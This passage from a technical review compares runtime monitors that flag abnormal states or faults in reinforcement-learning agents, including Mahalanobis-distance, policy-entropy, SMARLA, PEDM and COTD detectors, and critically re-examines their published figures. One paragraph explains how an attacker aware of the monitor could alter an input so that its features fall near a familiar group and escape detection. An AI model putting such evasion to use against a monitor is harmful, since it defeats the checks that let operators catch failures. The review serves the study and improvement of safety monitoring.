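Zhang and colleagues concluded that their detection strategies were effective. They measured accuracy, the share of states that the monitor classified correctly, on test sets in which half the states were abnormal, so guessing would give 50%. A monitor with 90% accuracy on such a set could catch 81% of abnormal states with a false alarm rate of 1%, or all of them with a false alarm rate of 20%. If one decision in a hundred is abnormal in operation, 45% of alarms would be genuine in the first case but only about 5% in the second.

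Müller and colleagues thought the tests were too easy. Screens from another game have different objects, colours and textures, so an ordinary image-recognition model could probably detect them. Noise is simple to simulate in advance, and engineers can train a network to tolerate it. They considered it unrealistic that an attacker could alter the observations directly and run calculations through the agent's network. They asked for abnormal situations that arise within the environment itself, such as road workers or a traffic sign missing from training.

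An attacker with that much access might also know about the monitor. The attacker could then alter a screen until its features lie near the centre of the "right" group, even though the agent should go left. MDX accepts a state that is close to any group, so the altered screen would get a low score.

The 2024 version extends the experiments beyond games to classical control tasks and driving scenarios. The Atari results are still best read as an early demonstration that policy features can contain a warning signal.

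### Use during training

Zhang and colleagues apply the method both to agents with a fixed policy and to agents that are still learning. For a fixed policy, the designers calculate the averages and covariances once. During training, every update to the network changes its features, so the old averages and covariances become invalid.

In the two-feature example, suppose one update shifts every feature vector by (1, −1). A state that used to lie at the average now has the features of Q, and its score rises from 0 to 10. The monitor raises an alarm although nothing in the game has changed. The designers therefore have to recalculate the summary with the current network, using recent states.

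A learning agent also reaches new situations because it is improving. If the training program discards every state that triggers an alarm, the agent cannot learn from the first states of a new level, and those states never enter the summary. If the program keeps them all, corrupted observations affect both the policy and the monitor. The robust calculation reduces the effect of corrupted observations but makes the exclusion of new states worse, because the states from a new level are at first few in number and far from the other states.

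### Replacing the cases with a summary

For a game with 18 actions, the maximum on the Atari console, MDX needs 18 averages, 18 covariance matrices and the numbers that convert 512 features into 50. These total about 50,000 numbers, or 0.2 MB, while a million stored feature vectors would take 2 GB. Scoring a state requires about 70,000 multiplications, compared with 512 million for a full scan of the stored vectors, and the policy network has to calculate the features anyway.

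The summary contains no past cases to show an operator. A nearest-neighbour monitor can display the most similar earlier screens and what the agent did in each. MDX can report that the score was 83 and that "left" was the nearest group. It could also identify the features that contributed most to the score, but a high value for feature 31 means little to someone deciding whether to stop a machine. Keeping one typical screen per action would take little memory, but the typical screen may look nothing like the one that caused the alarm.

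An average also merges good and bad experience. If the agent chose "left" in 10,000 recorded states, then succeeded from 9,000 of them and failed from 1,000, one ellipse covers them all. Designers could group successful and failed episodes separately if their features differ.

*Real-Time Operator Takeover for Visuomotor Diffusion Policy Training* (2025) measured Mahalanobis distances for rice-scooping robots, using a network's summaries of what the robots observed. The weakest policy started with the highest distance, and its distance peaked at about 160 when the spoon moved outside the target bowl and the robot got stuck. Two better policies had similar distances throughout, although one outperformed the other. The paper concludes that the distance is more useful for spotting failed or stuck states than for predicting how well a policy will perform.

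### Different situations with nearly the same features

Müller and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car whose only goal is to reach its destination on a motorway. The landscape beside the road had no effect on the reward, so training did not require the network to represent it. If a forest fire starts near the road while the lane, the traffic and the car's speed are the same as on an ordinary day, the smoke beyond the trees barely changes the features. The score stays low and the car drives on towards the fire. A distance between raw images might have registered the smoke, but it would also have reacted to every change of weather.

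They call the general problem the generalisation-detection dilemma. Engineers often train an agent to ignore irrelevant differences so that it performs well in new surroundings. The better this works, the less the features reflect those differences, including any that later turn out to matter.

Li and colleagues showed this effect in an image classifier trained to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which they then tested on dogs. Separating a cat from a truck does not require the details that separate a cat from a dog, and the features of cats and dogs overlapped heavily. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

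With larger networks and more varied images, Li and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on both normal and abnormal features. A real monitor could not do this because it has no abnormal examples. Even that classifier could not separate the harder sets cleanly. They treat the remaining error as irreducible for any method that uses these features. A more flexible classifier might do somewhat better, but no choice of distance can recover information that the network has discarded.

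### A separate network for the comparison

Designers can avoid relying on the policy's features by training a second network for the monitor. Saxena and Scheinker (2026), in *Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems*, did this for an agent that adjusts 22 magnets in a simulated particle accelerator. The monitor uses an autoencoder, a network trained to compress its input and then rebuild it. This one compresses 16,000 measurements of the beam's width and slope into three numbers. Training it to rebuild the whole beam profile favors retaining details that the policy may not need.

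Saxena and Scheinker trained the autoencoder on 680,000 normal beam profiles. If the Mahalanobis distance exceeds the threshold at run time, control switches to extremum seeking, which makes small adjustments and moves in the direction that improves the measured beam. It starts from the magnet settings the agent recommends, which saves time if those settings are still reasonable.

In the test, one magnet gradually moved by a metre, which never happened in training. The monitor did not directly measure the magnet's position, but the distance rose as the beam changed. Ordinary profiles mostly had distances of about 2 to 4, while those with the magnet far out of place had distances of about 5 to 6. Three numbers can't represent every possible change, so an abnormal profile may land among the normal ones after compression. The autoencoder's rebuilding error can still reveal such a profile if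 it can't be rebuilt accurately. This error also rose as the magnet moved.

The evidence is a plot of 8,192 ordinary profiles and 128 from the moving magnet, so it covers one kind of fault. Saxena and Scheinker describe the threshold as a setting to calibrate, with higher values leaving the agent in control for longer before the handover.

### Policy entropy

A monitor can also do without recorded experience and use only the agent's action probabilities. Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification*, proposed the entropy of these probabilities as the score:

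$$H(s)=-\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\ln \pi(a\mid s)$$

where π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the policy chooses action *a* in state *s*. With two actions at 50% each, the entropy is 0.69, the maximum. At 99% and 1% it is 0.06. Training usually makes an agent more decisive in the states it visits, so Sedlmeier and colleagues expected indecision to indicate a state it had not visited. The method needs only one network, unlike the ensembles that measure disagreement.

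They tested it in CoinRun, a game in which the agent runs and jumps through computer-generated levels to reach a coin. Each agent trained on four levels, and the monitor then had to distinguish states in those levels from states in newly generated ones. Eight of the 40 training runs produced an agent that reached the maximum reward, and the comparison included only those eight agents.

| Score | Median AUROC |
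|---|---|
| Entropy, after the first training update | 0.74 |
| SO-GAAL, a separately trained anomaly detector | 0.69 |
| Autoencoder | 0.65 |
| MO-GAAL, a variant of SO-GAAL | 0.65 |
| Entropy, fully trained agent | 0.63 |

The entropy score worked best with a policy that had hardly learned to play. With the finished agents, the AUROC ranged from 0.52 to 0.76. Sedlmeier and colleagues suggest that the network first learns general features of the screen and later concentrates on features that help it win, which may be less useful for detection. They had not tested this explanation, but it fits the forest-fire example. An operator could use the early policy purely as a monitor for the finished one, but would then have to run two networks.

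Some of the errors may come from the labels. The researchers labeled every state in the new levels abnormal, although parts of those levels may look much like the training levels, and the agent may play them well.

The entropy score fails when the agent is confident but wrong. In the simplest cart policy, moving to a state ten times further out raised the probability of the preferred push from 73% to 99.995%, which lowered the entropy from 0.58 to 0.0005. If the correct push there is the opposite one, the agent will almost certainly choose the wrong push, and the monitor will rate the state as far more familiar than the ordinary one. Changing the threshold cannot fix this, because any threshold that flags the distant state also flags the ordinary one.

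The Mahalanobis distance would detect that state if its features also lay far outside the training groups. Neither it nor entropy would help with the forest fire. The last layer calculates the action probabilities from the features, so a change that doesn't affect the features doesn't affect the entropy either.

Like Chernova and Veloso's confidence check, the entropy score raises false alarms when the agent has several equally good choices, such as passing an obstacle on either side. PPO can add to these false alarms because its training often rewards a little randomness to keep the agent exploring.

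## Predicting safety violations from recorded episodes: SMARLA

*SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) trains a monitor on recorded episodes labelled safe or unsafe. At every step, the monitor estimates the probability that the current episode will end in a safety violation. Policy entropy and the Mahalanobis distance depend only on what the agent's network computes in the current state, whereas this monitor learns from how earlier episodes ended, so it can raise an alarm even in a familiar state.

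SMARLA works with agents that learn action values *Q*, choose from a fixed list of actions and don't act at random. The researchers build the record by running the finished agent from many starting states. They label an episode unsafe if a violation occurs in it, and save the agent's action values for every state in the episode.

### Merging states by their action values

The cart agent's record contains 424,962 different states, far too many for a program to learn what each one means for safety. SMARLA merges states that the agent values alike. It sorts the values into intervals of width *d* by dividing each value by *d* and rounding up to a whole number:

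$$c_a(s)=\lceil Q(s,a)/d\rceil$$

Two states belong to the same abstract state if $c_a$ is the same in both for every action *a*. With *d* = 5, four states of a cart might merge as follows.

| State | Value of "left" | Value of "right" | Divided by 5 and rounded up | Abstract state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.0 | 44.9 | 9, 9 | A |
| 2 | 44.0 | 41.0 | 9, 9 | A |
| 3 | 41.0 | 45.1 | 9, 10 | B |
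| 4 | 12.0 | 18.0 | 3, 4 | C |

States 1 and 2 merge even though the agent pushes right in one and left in the other. A boundary at 45 keeps states 1 and 3 separate, although they differ by only 0.2 in one value.

Zolfagharian (2024), in *Safety and Reliability of DRL Agents Through Testing and Safety Monitoring*, considers but rejects merging states whose values differ by less than a fixed amount. This removes the boundaries but does not produce clear groups. If the limit is 4, a value of 43 matches both 40 and 46, but 40 and 46 don't match each other. He also rejects merging all states in which the agent prefers the same action. In the example, this would group state 4 with states 1 and 3, although its low values suggest the agent is in trouble.

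### From visited states to a probability

SMARLA describes an episode by a list with one entry per abstract state. An entry is 1 if the episode has visited that state and 0 if not. If the cart goes through states 1, 2, 3 and 1, it has visited abstract states A and B but not C, so the list is (1, 1, 0). If it then enters state 4, the list becomes (1, 1, 1).

The list doesn't include the order or number of visits. Once the cart has been in C, its entry stays at 1 for the rest of the episode, even if the cart recovers at the next step. A second version of SMARLA counts the visits, which would give (3, 1, 0) after the first four steps. Zolfagharian and colleagues leave the order of visits for future work.

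A random forest turns the list into a probability. It combines many decision trees, each of which asks a sequence of yes-or-no questions, such as "Has the episode visited C?", to classify the episode as safe or unsafe. Each tree learns from a different random sample of the recorded episodes and chooses each question from a random selection of abstract states. The forest's estimate is the average over all trees. In tests, the forest was more accurate than a nearest-neighbour method and single decision trees.

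The forest learns from complete episodes but makes predictions during unfinished ones, whose lists contain few visits. Collisions cut driving episodes short, so a short list can resemble one from a crash. This may explain why, in the driving task, the version that counts visits gave an estimated probability that started above the alarm threshold when the intervals were wide, then fell as safe episodes continued. Zolfagharian and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing a *d* for which the estimate starts below the threshold.

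### Three alarm rules

SMARLA also calculates a confidence interval around the estimate at each step:

$$\bar X(t)\pm 1.96\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt m}$$

Here $\bar X(t)$ is the average of the trees' predictions at step *t*, σ is their standard deviation and *m* is the number of trees. The monitor can raise an alarm when the upper end of the interval reaches 50%, when the estimate does, or when the lower end does. The upper end reaches 50% first, so using it gives the earliest warning but also the most false alarms. Waiting for the lower end gives the fewest false alarms but may leave too little time to act.

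If each tree votes simply "safe" or "unsafe", the number of "unsafe" votes needed for an alarm is as follows.

| Rule | With 100 trees | With 1,000 trees |
|---|---|---|
| Upper end of the interval | 41 | 470 |
| Estimated probability | 50 | 500 |
| Lower end of the interval | 60 | 531 |

The three rules therefore apply different thresholds to the same vote. Adding trees brings these thresholds closer together, even without more recorded episodes. The interval shows how much the average might change with a different set of trees, not how well the record determines the real risk. Zolfagharian and colleagues interpret the upper end to mean that the actual probability has a 97.5% chance of being below it. The formula doesn't support that interpretation, because all the trees learn from the same recorded episodes and can share the same error.

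Designers can also change the 50% threshold directly. In tests with 25%, 50% and 75%, the lowest threshold gave the earliest alarms but the most false ones, and the highest gave later alarms and missed more violations. The researchers recommend starting at about 50%.

### Results in three simulated tasks

In Cart-Pole, an episode lasts at most 200 steps, and a violation occurs when the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre. In Mountain-Car, a car with a weak engine has to drive back and forth in a valley to climb the hill on the right, and crossing the left edge is a violation. In Highway Driving, a car travels among other vehicles on a three-lane road for up to 30 steps, and a collision is a violation.

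| | Mountain-Car | Cart-Pole | Highway Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval width *d* | 5 | 0.11 | 0.2 |
| Different states recorded | 247,035 | 424,962 | 115,730 |
| Abstract states | 13,171 | 1,659 | 136 |
| Training episodes | 2,200 | 2,200 | 4,000 |
| Unsafe training episodes | 279 | 215 | 222 |
| Violations in 1,000 test episodes | 132 | 99 | 59 |
| Violations predicted | 132 | 99 | 40 |
| Highest stable F1, upper-end rule | 99% | 99% | 85% |

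This F1 averages two scores, one for recognising unsafe episodes and one for recognising safe ones. The next table compares the alarm rules on the same 1,000 episodes per task.

| Task | Rule | Average step of alarm | Average steps left before the violation | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain-Car | Upper end | 21.0 | 74.2 | 2 |
| | Estimate | 32.5 | 62.7 | 1 |
| | Lower end | 44.4 | 50.8 | 1 |
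| Cart-Pole | Upper end | 41.4 | 104.5 | 11 |
| | Estimate | 48.8 | 96.5 | 2 |
| | Lower end | 56.9 | 83.4 | 0 |
| Highway Driving | Upper end | 4.0 | 3.1 | 46 |
| | Estimate | 4.2 | 2.9 | 40 |
| | Lower end | 3.6 | 3.0 | 38 |

The two simpler tasks show the intended trade-off between earlier warnings and false alarms. For the cart, the upper end gives about 21 more steps of warning than the lower end, but with 11 false alarms among 901 safe episodes. Zolfagharian and colleagues prefer the upper end for this reason. They compared the rules and thresholds on the same episodes that supply the main results, so the figures might be slightly worse on new episodes.

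Highway Driving is much harder. SMARLA missed 19 of the 59 collisions, and with the upper-end rule it raised more false alarms than the 40 correct ones it reports. Alarms came about three steps before the collision on average, and only one step before it in the worst case. In any given episode, the lower end cannot reach 50% before the upper end does. The lower-end rule still appears to be the fastest on average, so its average must cover a different set of episodes, probably because it missed some that the other rules caught late.

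The published F1 scores for driving overstate how well SMARLA would perform in operation. With visit counts, F1 reached 94% by step 25, yet SMARLA raised 67 false alarms over the test. Even if it had caught all 59 collisions, that many false alarms would limit F1 to about 80%. The discrepancy probably arises because the researchers calculate F1 separately at each step. An episode whose estimate rises above 50% and later drops below that then counts as correctly judged, although in operation the fallback would already have taken over.

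The collisions SMARLA caught happened, on average, at about step 7. The researchers report F1 scores of about 82% at step 10 and 85% at step 15, but many of the collisions had already happened by then.

The paper also reports precision and recall weighted by the number of safe and unsafe episodes, with a weighted recall of 96.6% at step 10 of the driving task. Since 941 of the 1,000 episodes were safe, a monitor that never raised an alarm would have a weighted recall of 94.1%. Recall for collisions alone was 40 out of 59, or 68%.

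In one recorded collision, the alarm came late. The car moved to the right-hand lane, sped up to overtake, and came up behind a slower vehicle. The estimated probability of a violation began to rise at step 12 and passed 50% at step 14, when the car was already closing in. The researchers let this and all other test episodes continue after the alarm, so the results don't show whether a fallback could have prevented the violations.

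### Finding enough failures

Zolfagharian and colleagues say that a scarcity of unsafe episodes could hamper training. Their agents failed in about 6 to 13% of episodes, far more often than an operator of a real machine would accept. If the cart agent failed once in a thousand episodes, collecting 215 failures would take about 215,000 episodes. At that failure rate, with the cart's false alarm rate of 1.2% and no missed failures, only about 8% of alarms would be correct.

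The SMARLA paper suggests adding failures from late in the agent's training, when it already behaves much like the finished agent. Designers would first have to run the states in those episodes through the final network, since its action values determine the abstract states. The earlier agent may also have failed in ways that the finished one no longer does.

Automated testing is another source. Zolfagharian's thesis also presents STARLA, a tool that searches for starting states and actions that lead to failures, using the same merging and a random forest. On Cart-Pole and Mountain-Car, it found significantly more failures than random testing with the same number of episodes. The SMARLA experiments did not use such a search.

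In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Kang, You and colleagues (2026) trained monitors on failures found by testing tools. They compared random testing with five fuzzers, programs that automatically generate many unusual test cases. In random tests, the agents failed 1.1% of the time in Mountain-Car, 1.6% with a two-legged robot and 7.2% in the CARLA driving simulator. To exclude impossible test cases, the researchers counted a failure only if a second, independently trained agent succeeded from the same start.

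The monitors were typically more than 95% accurate, even on crashes found by a tool that hadn't supplied their training data, which suggests they learned more than the peculiarities of one tool. As in the MDX tests, however, accuracy alone doesn't give a false alarm rate. Kang and colleagues also found that MDPFuzz, the fuzzer that found the most crashes, produced less varied ones than SeqDivFuzz. A large record from one tool may therefore leave out entire kinds of failure.

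The FAIL-Detect method in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) gets around the shortage differently, because it does not require collecting failed runs in advance.

### Unseen abstract states and time per decision

An agent in operation can enter an abstract state that is missing from the training record and therefore from the list. Zolfagharian and colleagues considered stopping the agent when this happens, but chose to ignore such states because their test episodes contained only a few of them and SMARLA could still assess the episodes from their other states.

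Ignoring unseen abstract states is riskier when conditions change. If an episode consisted entirely of such states, every entry in the list would stay at 0. The estimate would then stay at its starting value, below the threshold, and the monitor would never raise an alarm. Designers could count unseen states separately and treat several in a row as a warning that the agent is in an unfamiliar situation.

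Computing time is a smaller problem. The agent calculates its action values anyway, and each prediction took a few milliseconds. Choosing *d* takes longer, because every candidate width requires training a new forest. All the experiments took about four weeks on a desktop computer with a graphics card.

### Whether SMARLA is a black-box method

Zolfagharian and colleagues call SMARLA black-box because it doesn't need the network's weights or training data. Their definition of black-box access includes the action values, which are the outputs of the network's last layer. Many closed products would provide only the chosen action, and SMARLA would not work with them unless the manufacturer also made the action values available.

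SMARLA does not depend on the type of input. The same program can monitor an agent that receives four numbers or one that receives a camera image, as long as the agent calculates a value for each action. SMARLA does not work directly for agents that learn only a policy, or for robots whose actions are continuous quantities such as the force on a joint.

The monitor also misses whatever the network misses. If smoke beyond the roadside trees doesn't change the action values, it doesn't change the abstract state either. As with MDX, the designers have to rebuild the monitor whenever they retrain the agent.

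The values don't have to be accurate, however. In Mountain-Car, no episode can have a total reward below about −400, so with *d* = 1,000 all realistic values would round to the same number. Yet prediction accuracy began to fall only above that width, which suggests that the network's values were far outside the realistic range. The forest can still use wrong values if the same errors occur before each failure.

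### A new kind of failure

SMARLA can recognise a new failure only if the action values leading up to it resemble those in recorded unsafe episodes. Zolfagharian and colleagues state this as an assumption, and acknowledge that a monitor cannot learn from unobserved events. Merging states helps when the agent assigns similar action values to new states and recorded ones. For example, a cart that drifts towards the end of the track at a slightly different speed than any recorded cart may still pass through the same abstract states.

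In the Cart-Pole test, only leaving the track counts as a violation. An episode in which the pole falls near the centre is labelled safe, so the forest would learn to associate the states before the fall with safety. If the motor lost half its force and the pole began to fall near the centre, the monitor might lower its estimate of the risk.

Even with correct labels, the motor fault could go unnoticed at first. The network calculates its values from the cart's position and movement, and those values reflect how pushes worked in training. They fall only once the weak pushes have led to a bad state. In all three tasks, the test episodes came from the same agent and simulator as the training episodes, so the results provide no evidence about faults of this kind.

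### Labelling steps and modelling risk

No one appears to have independently replicated SMARLA, although its code and data are public. Later work has addressed two of SMARLA's weaknesses: it uses one label for a whole episode and lacks a sound measure of uncertainty.

An episode that ends in a crash may have been normal for most of its length. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) compares four ways to label the steps of failed episodes for robots that follow written instructions. For a failure at step 80 with a 10-step window, the labels would be as follows.

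| Method | Steps before 70 | Steps 70 to 80 | Steps after 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-onset | failure | failure | left out |
| Onset | normal | failure | left out |
| Post-onset | normal | failure | failure |
| Trajectory | failure | failure | failure |

A monitor called SAFE uses the last method. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) argues that this adds noise because it labels normal actions as failures. SMARLA labels each episode's list of abstract states rather than its individual steps, but the list still includes every state visited before the trouble began. The forest can learn to ignore states that are equally common in safe episodes if the record contains enough safe and unsafe episodes. Labelling each step separately requires someone to determine when each failure began.

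This kind of learning has also been tested outside simple simulations, on physical robots. In *ReAP* (2026), a version of SAFE had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on failed and successful runs) of 69% for folding cloth, 89% for stacking plates and 68% for picking up cubes. Guessing would give 50%. This version of SAFE added no measurable time to the 67 milliseconds the robot took per decision.

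Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, criticise monitors that learn a classifier directly from data, because these typically need many examples and are often inaccurate. Their own monitor first learns a model of how the system moves from state to state. The model gives a range for each probability, based on how often the simulation runs contained that transition. The monitor then calculates the risk of a violation within a set number of steps, using the most dangerous probabilities that the ranges allow:

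$$M(\tau)=\max_{H}\,R_H(\tau)$$

where τ is the sequence of observations so far, *H* is any model within the ranges and $R_H$ is the risk under that model. If a vehicle has a 10 to 30% chance of moving onto the runway in front of a landing plane, the monitor assumes 30%. More data narrow this range, whereas SMARLA's interval can narrow merely because the forest has more trees.

If the real probabilities lie within the ranges, the monitor never estimates a lower risk than an ideal monitor with the same observations would. Skurka and colleagues report higher safety and accuracy than with classifiers trained on the same amount of data. But designers must specify the possible states and transitions in advance, for example from the laws of motion. That is feasible for a few vehicles near a runway but much harder for an agent that acts on camera images. A fault that makes an excluded transition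 possible would also invalidate the guarantee.

Acting on predicted risk can stop an agent from completing its tasks. *ProbGuard* (2025) applies a similar method to agents controlled by large language models and intervenes when the predicted probability of remaining safe is too low. In one test with an embodied agent (one that carries out physical tasks), prioritizing safety reduced the share of completed tasks to 10.42%.

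## Checking whether actions have the effects seen in training

Suppose a self-driving car's brakes have weakened. When the agent brakes for an obstacle as it always has, the car slows down less than it used to. Every speed and distance on the way still occurs many times in the record, so a monitor that looks for unfamiliar states raises no alarm, and SMARLA may raise one only late. A monitor can detect the fault earlier by learning from recorded transitions what should follow each state and action, then comparing this prediction with what happens.

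### A car with weakened brakes

Suppose the agent makes ten decisions a second. In the record, full braking reduced the car's speed by 0.8 metres per second at each step, with a standard deviation of 0.05. With the fault, full braking reduces the speed by only 0.5 metres per second at each step.

| What the monitor checks | Live value | Values in the record | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | 20 m/s, 30 m from the obstacle | Many similar cases | Familiar |
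| Action in that state | Full braking | Common | Supported |
| Change in speed, ignoring the action | −0.5 m/s | 0 to −0.8 m/s, depending on how hard the agent braked | Ordinary |
| Change in speed after full braking | −0.5 m/s | About −0.8 m/s | Unexpected |

The third check misses the fault because lighter braking slowed the car by the same amount in training. The fourth check detects the fault because it takes the action into account.

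A dynamics model is a program, usually a neural network, that predicts the next state from the current state and action. Designers train it on recorded transitions, and the simplest score is the size of the model's prediction error. Here the model predicts that full braking will slow the car from 20.0 to 19.2 metres per second. The car slows only to 19.5, so the error is 0.3 metres per second, or six standard deviations.

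### PEDM: a thousand guesses about the next state

Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023) introduced the Probabilistic Ensemble Dynamics Model (PEDM) in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*. Later researchers still use this monitor as a standard of comparison. The team ran a trained agent for 50 normal episodes and used 90% of the data to train five networks, each on its own random sample of the transitions. For each variable of the next state, each network outputs the mean and spread of a bell curve.

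After each step, PEDM draws 200 possible next states from each network's bell curves, 1,000 in all. It calculates the squared error of every guess and takes the smallest as the score:

$$z=\min_{j=1,\dots,1000}\ \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left(\hat s^{(j)}_{t+1,i}-s_{t+1,i}\right)^2$$

where *d* is the number of state variables and $\hat s^{(j)}$ is guess number *j*. The researchers also tried the average, median and largest error. The smallest worked best, because one correct guess is enough to show that a transition is normal.

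Suppose the five networks agree about the car, and speed is the only variable. With healthy brakes, some guess will almost exactly match the real change in speed, so the score is practically zero. With the weakened brakes, the nearest guess is a drop of about 0.64 metres per second, and the score is about 0.02. But if the brakes had lost only an eighth of their force, the speed would fall by 0.7 metres per second, and some guesses would be close enough to make the score practically zero again. Haider and colleagues acknowledge that with enough guesses the smallest error would approach zero even for abnormal transitions, although they did not see this in their tests. More state variables reduce the problem, since a single guess then has to match all of them.

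They tested PEDM on a cart with a pole, a running robot (HalfCheetah) and two robot arms (Pusher and Reacher). Partway through each episode they changed the weight of the robot's parts, altered its actions or pushed it with a constant force. "Minor" disturbances changed the original values by 1%, and "severe" ones by up to 100%. The table gives AUROCs.

| Score | Cart | HalfCheetah | Pusher | Reacher |
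|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM, severe disturbances | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Nearest neighbours, states only, severe | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Nearest neighbours, whole transitions, severe | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Spread of PEDM's guesses, severe | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| PEDM, minor disturbances | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.47 |

The cart shows the advantage of checking outcomes. Its agent corrected even severe disturbances, losing only 2% of its reward. Because it stayed in familiar states, the nearest-neighbour score was no better than guessing at detecting the disturbances. However, an operator who only wants warnings of failure would count most of PEDM's alarms here as false.

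The score in the fourth row is how much the networks' guesses differ, similar to the ensemble disagreement used for driving. It does not depend on the observed next state, so a brake fault cannot affect it until the car enters a state where the networks disagree. Haider and colleagues suspect that the networks often make similar mistakes with high confidence in abnormal states.

A threshold that worked well for one task worked poorly for another. When the researchers used the highest error in five normal episodes, the F1 score was 0.92 for the cart but only 0.60 for HalfCheetah. About half the test steps were abnormal, so a monitor that raised an alarm at every step would have an F1 of about 0.67. HalfCheetah's episodes have 1,000 steps, compared with 150 or 200 in the other tasks, so one extreme error is more likely to push the threshold too high. With the average error as the threshold,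 HalfCheetah's F1 rose to 0.83, but the cart's fell to 0.62.

PEDM also detected several kinds of sensor fault, although it did poorly on slow sensor drift in some tasks, with an AUROC of 0.57 for the cart. A faulty speedometer can therefore trigger the same alarm as faulty brakes, and an engineer can't tell from the score alone which one to repair.

### Small changes in a braking car

A monitor may detect a small fault only when it averages its errors over many steps. Gardille and Ahmad (2023), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via OOD Dynamics Detection in Autonomous Driving System*, tried this with an emergency-braking agent in the CARLA driving simulator. The agent receives the car's speed and its estimated distance from the obstacle ahead, and every 0.1 seconds it chooses to brake or accelerate.

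In training conditions, the dynamics model should err equally in both directions, so the errors should average about zero. A fault shifts the average. The researchers test for this with

$$\tau=\frac{\bar D}{\hat\sigma/\sqrt T}$$

where $\bar D$ is the average error over the last *T* steps, with its sign, and $\hat\sigma$ is the errors' standard deviation. Some situations are harder to predict than others, so a second network estimates the standard deviation for each state and action.

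When Gardille and Ahmad increased the car's acceleration by 10%, the agent sometimes hit the obstacle, and their method detected the change with an AUROC of 0.82. In heavy rain at sunset, the network that processes the camera images overestimated the distance, and the AUROC was 0.93. They consider the test meaningful only with more than 50 steps, or five seconds, during which a car at 10 metres per second travels 50 metres.

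With 50 independent errors, the average must shift by about 0.28 standard deviations to reach the 5% significance level. For the car with weak brakes, that would be a loss of less than 2% of its braking force. But consecutive errors are rarely independent, so a real monitor would raise more false alarms than the formula implies. The test could also miss a brake that alternately grabs and slips, because the errors would cancel out.

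The simulated car responds to commands with a delay, so the researchers had to include earlier speeds, distances and actions in the state. Without them, the same state and action could lead to different outcomes even when the car was working properly.

### State-based and environment-based OOD execution

*Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways an agent can leave its training conditions. In state-based out-of-distribution (OOD) execution, the agent reaches a state it encountered too rarely in training, as when a car drives faster than ever before. In environment-based OOD execution, states and actions lead to different outcomes than in training, as when a car's brakes have weakened.

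Their state-based category also includes states where the outcome is so random that the choice of action hardly matters, such as a car sliding on ice. Under this definition, an alarm in such a state is correct even if the agent has been in that state thousands of times, although most other monitors would classify it as familiar.

The detector COTD uses five conditional variational autoencoders, which compress and rebuild the next state, given the current state as an additional input. The networks learn to rebuild common transitions from training, so a large error suggests an unusual transition. COTD does not use the action as an input, which works if the policy is deterministic.

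Because an autoencoder receives the next state as input, it may reconstruct even an abnormal one accurately if the compressed version retains enough detail. The monitor will then miss the fault.

### What the guarantee covers

Prashant and colleagues claim that COTD guarantees a detection rate of 1 − δ, where the designer chooses δ. COTD sorts the reconstruction errors for a set of normal steps from smallest to largest and sets the threshold at the error a fraction δ of the way up the list. It raises an alarm if all five networks have errors at or above the threshold.

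For a 95% detection rate, δ is 0.05, so 95% of normal errors are above the threshold. With a single network, about 95% of normal transitions would therefore trigger an alarm. The claim about abnormal transitions also assumes that their errors tend to be at least as large as normal ones, which is plausible but can't be confirmed from the normal data. A program that raised alarms at random in 95% of steps would also meet the guarantee.

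Using five networks reduces false alarms because all five errors must reach the threshold for an alarm. The false alarm rate is then between 75% and 95%, depending on how often the networks agree. However, the assumption about abnormal errors now guarantees only a 75% detection rate, because each network could prevent a different 5% of the alarms. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate brings many false alarms, but not that the extra networks weaken the guarantee.

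The conformal threshold in MDX limits false alarms instead. Setting δ = 0.99 in COTD would also keep false alarms to about 1%, but the guaranteed detection rate would then be at most 1%. The actual detection rate might be much higher if faults cause large errors.

The researchers tested COTD in four simulated tasks, with 2,000 episodes each. They left the environment unchanged in half the episodes. In the rest, they either altered the actions at random or changed physical settings such as gravity, weight or pole length. They report AUROC, so the results do not test the guarantee at any particular δ.

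| Condition | Detector | Lunar Lander | Ant | Pendulum | Cart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment-based | COTD | 0.762 | 0.814 | 0.733 | 0.747 |
| | PEDM | 0.648 | 0.799 | 0.706 | 0.691 |
| | DEXTER | 0.657 | 0.671 | 0.697 | 0.706 |
| State-based | COTD | 0.852 | 0.936 | 0.797 | 0.771 |
| | UBOOD | 0.850 | 0.877 | 0.823 | 0.755 |

DEXTER summarises whole windows of behaviour, and UBOOD measures the uncertainty of the agent's value estimates. The paper's gain of "up to 17%" is the relative difference between COTD (0.762) and PEDM (0.648) in Lunar Lander, an absolute difference of 0.114. In Ant, the gain over PEDM is only about 2%. COTD's wider coverage may be more useful than these gains, since PEDM and DEXTER are not designed to detect state-based cases.

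### Predicting the transition backwards

A large prediction error can mean that something is wrong or that the situation is hard to predict, such as the moment a robot's foot touches the ground. Mittag and colleagues tried to separate these cases with action-conditioned transition irreversibility (ACTI). They train one network to predict the next state from the current state and action, and another to predict the current state from the next state and the same action. If a transition is hard to predict in both directions, the difficulty should cancel out when the monitor compares the two errors.

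Each network's errors on normal data define a bell curve, which gives the likelihood of a new transition. The difference between the two log-likelihoods is

$$i_t=\log q_f(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)-\log q_r(s_t\mid s_{t+1},a_t)$$

where $q_f$ is the forward likelihood and $q_r$ the reverse one. ACTI compares this with its normal value at the same step of an episode:

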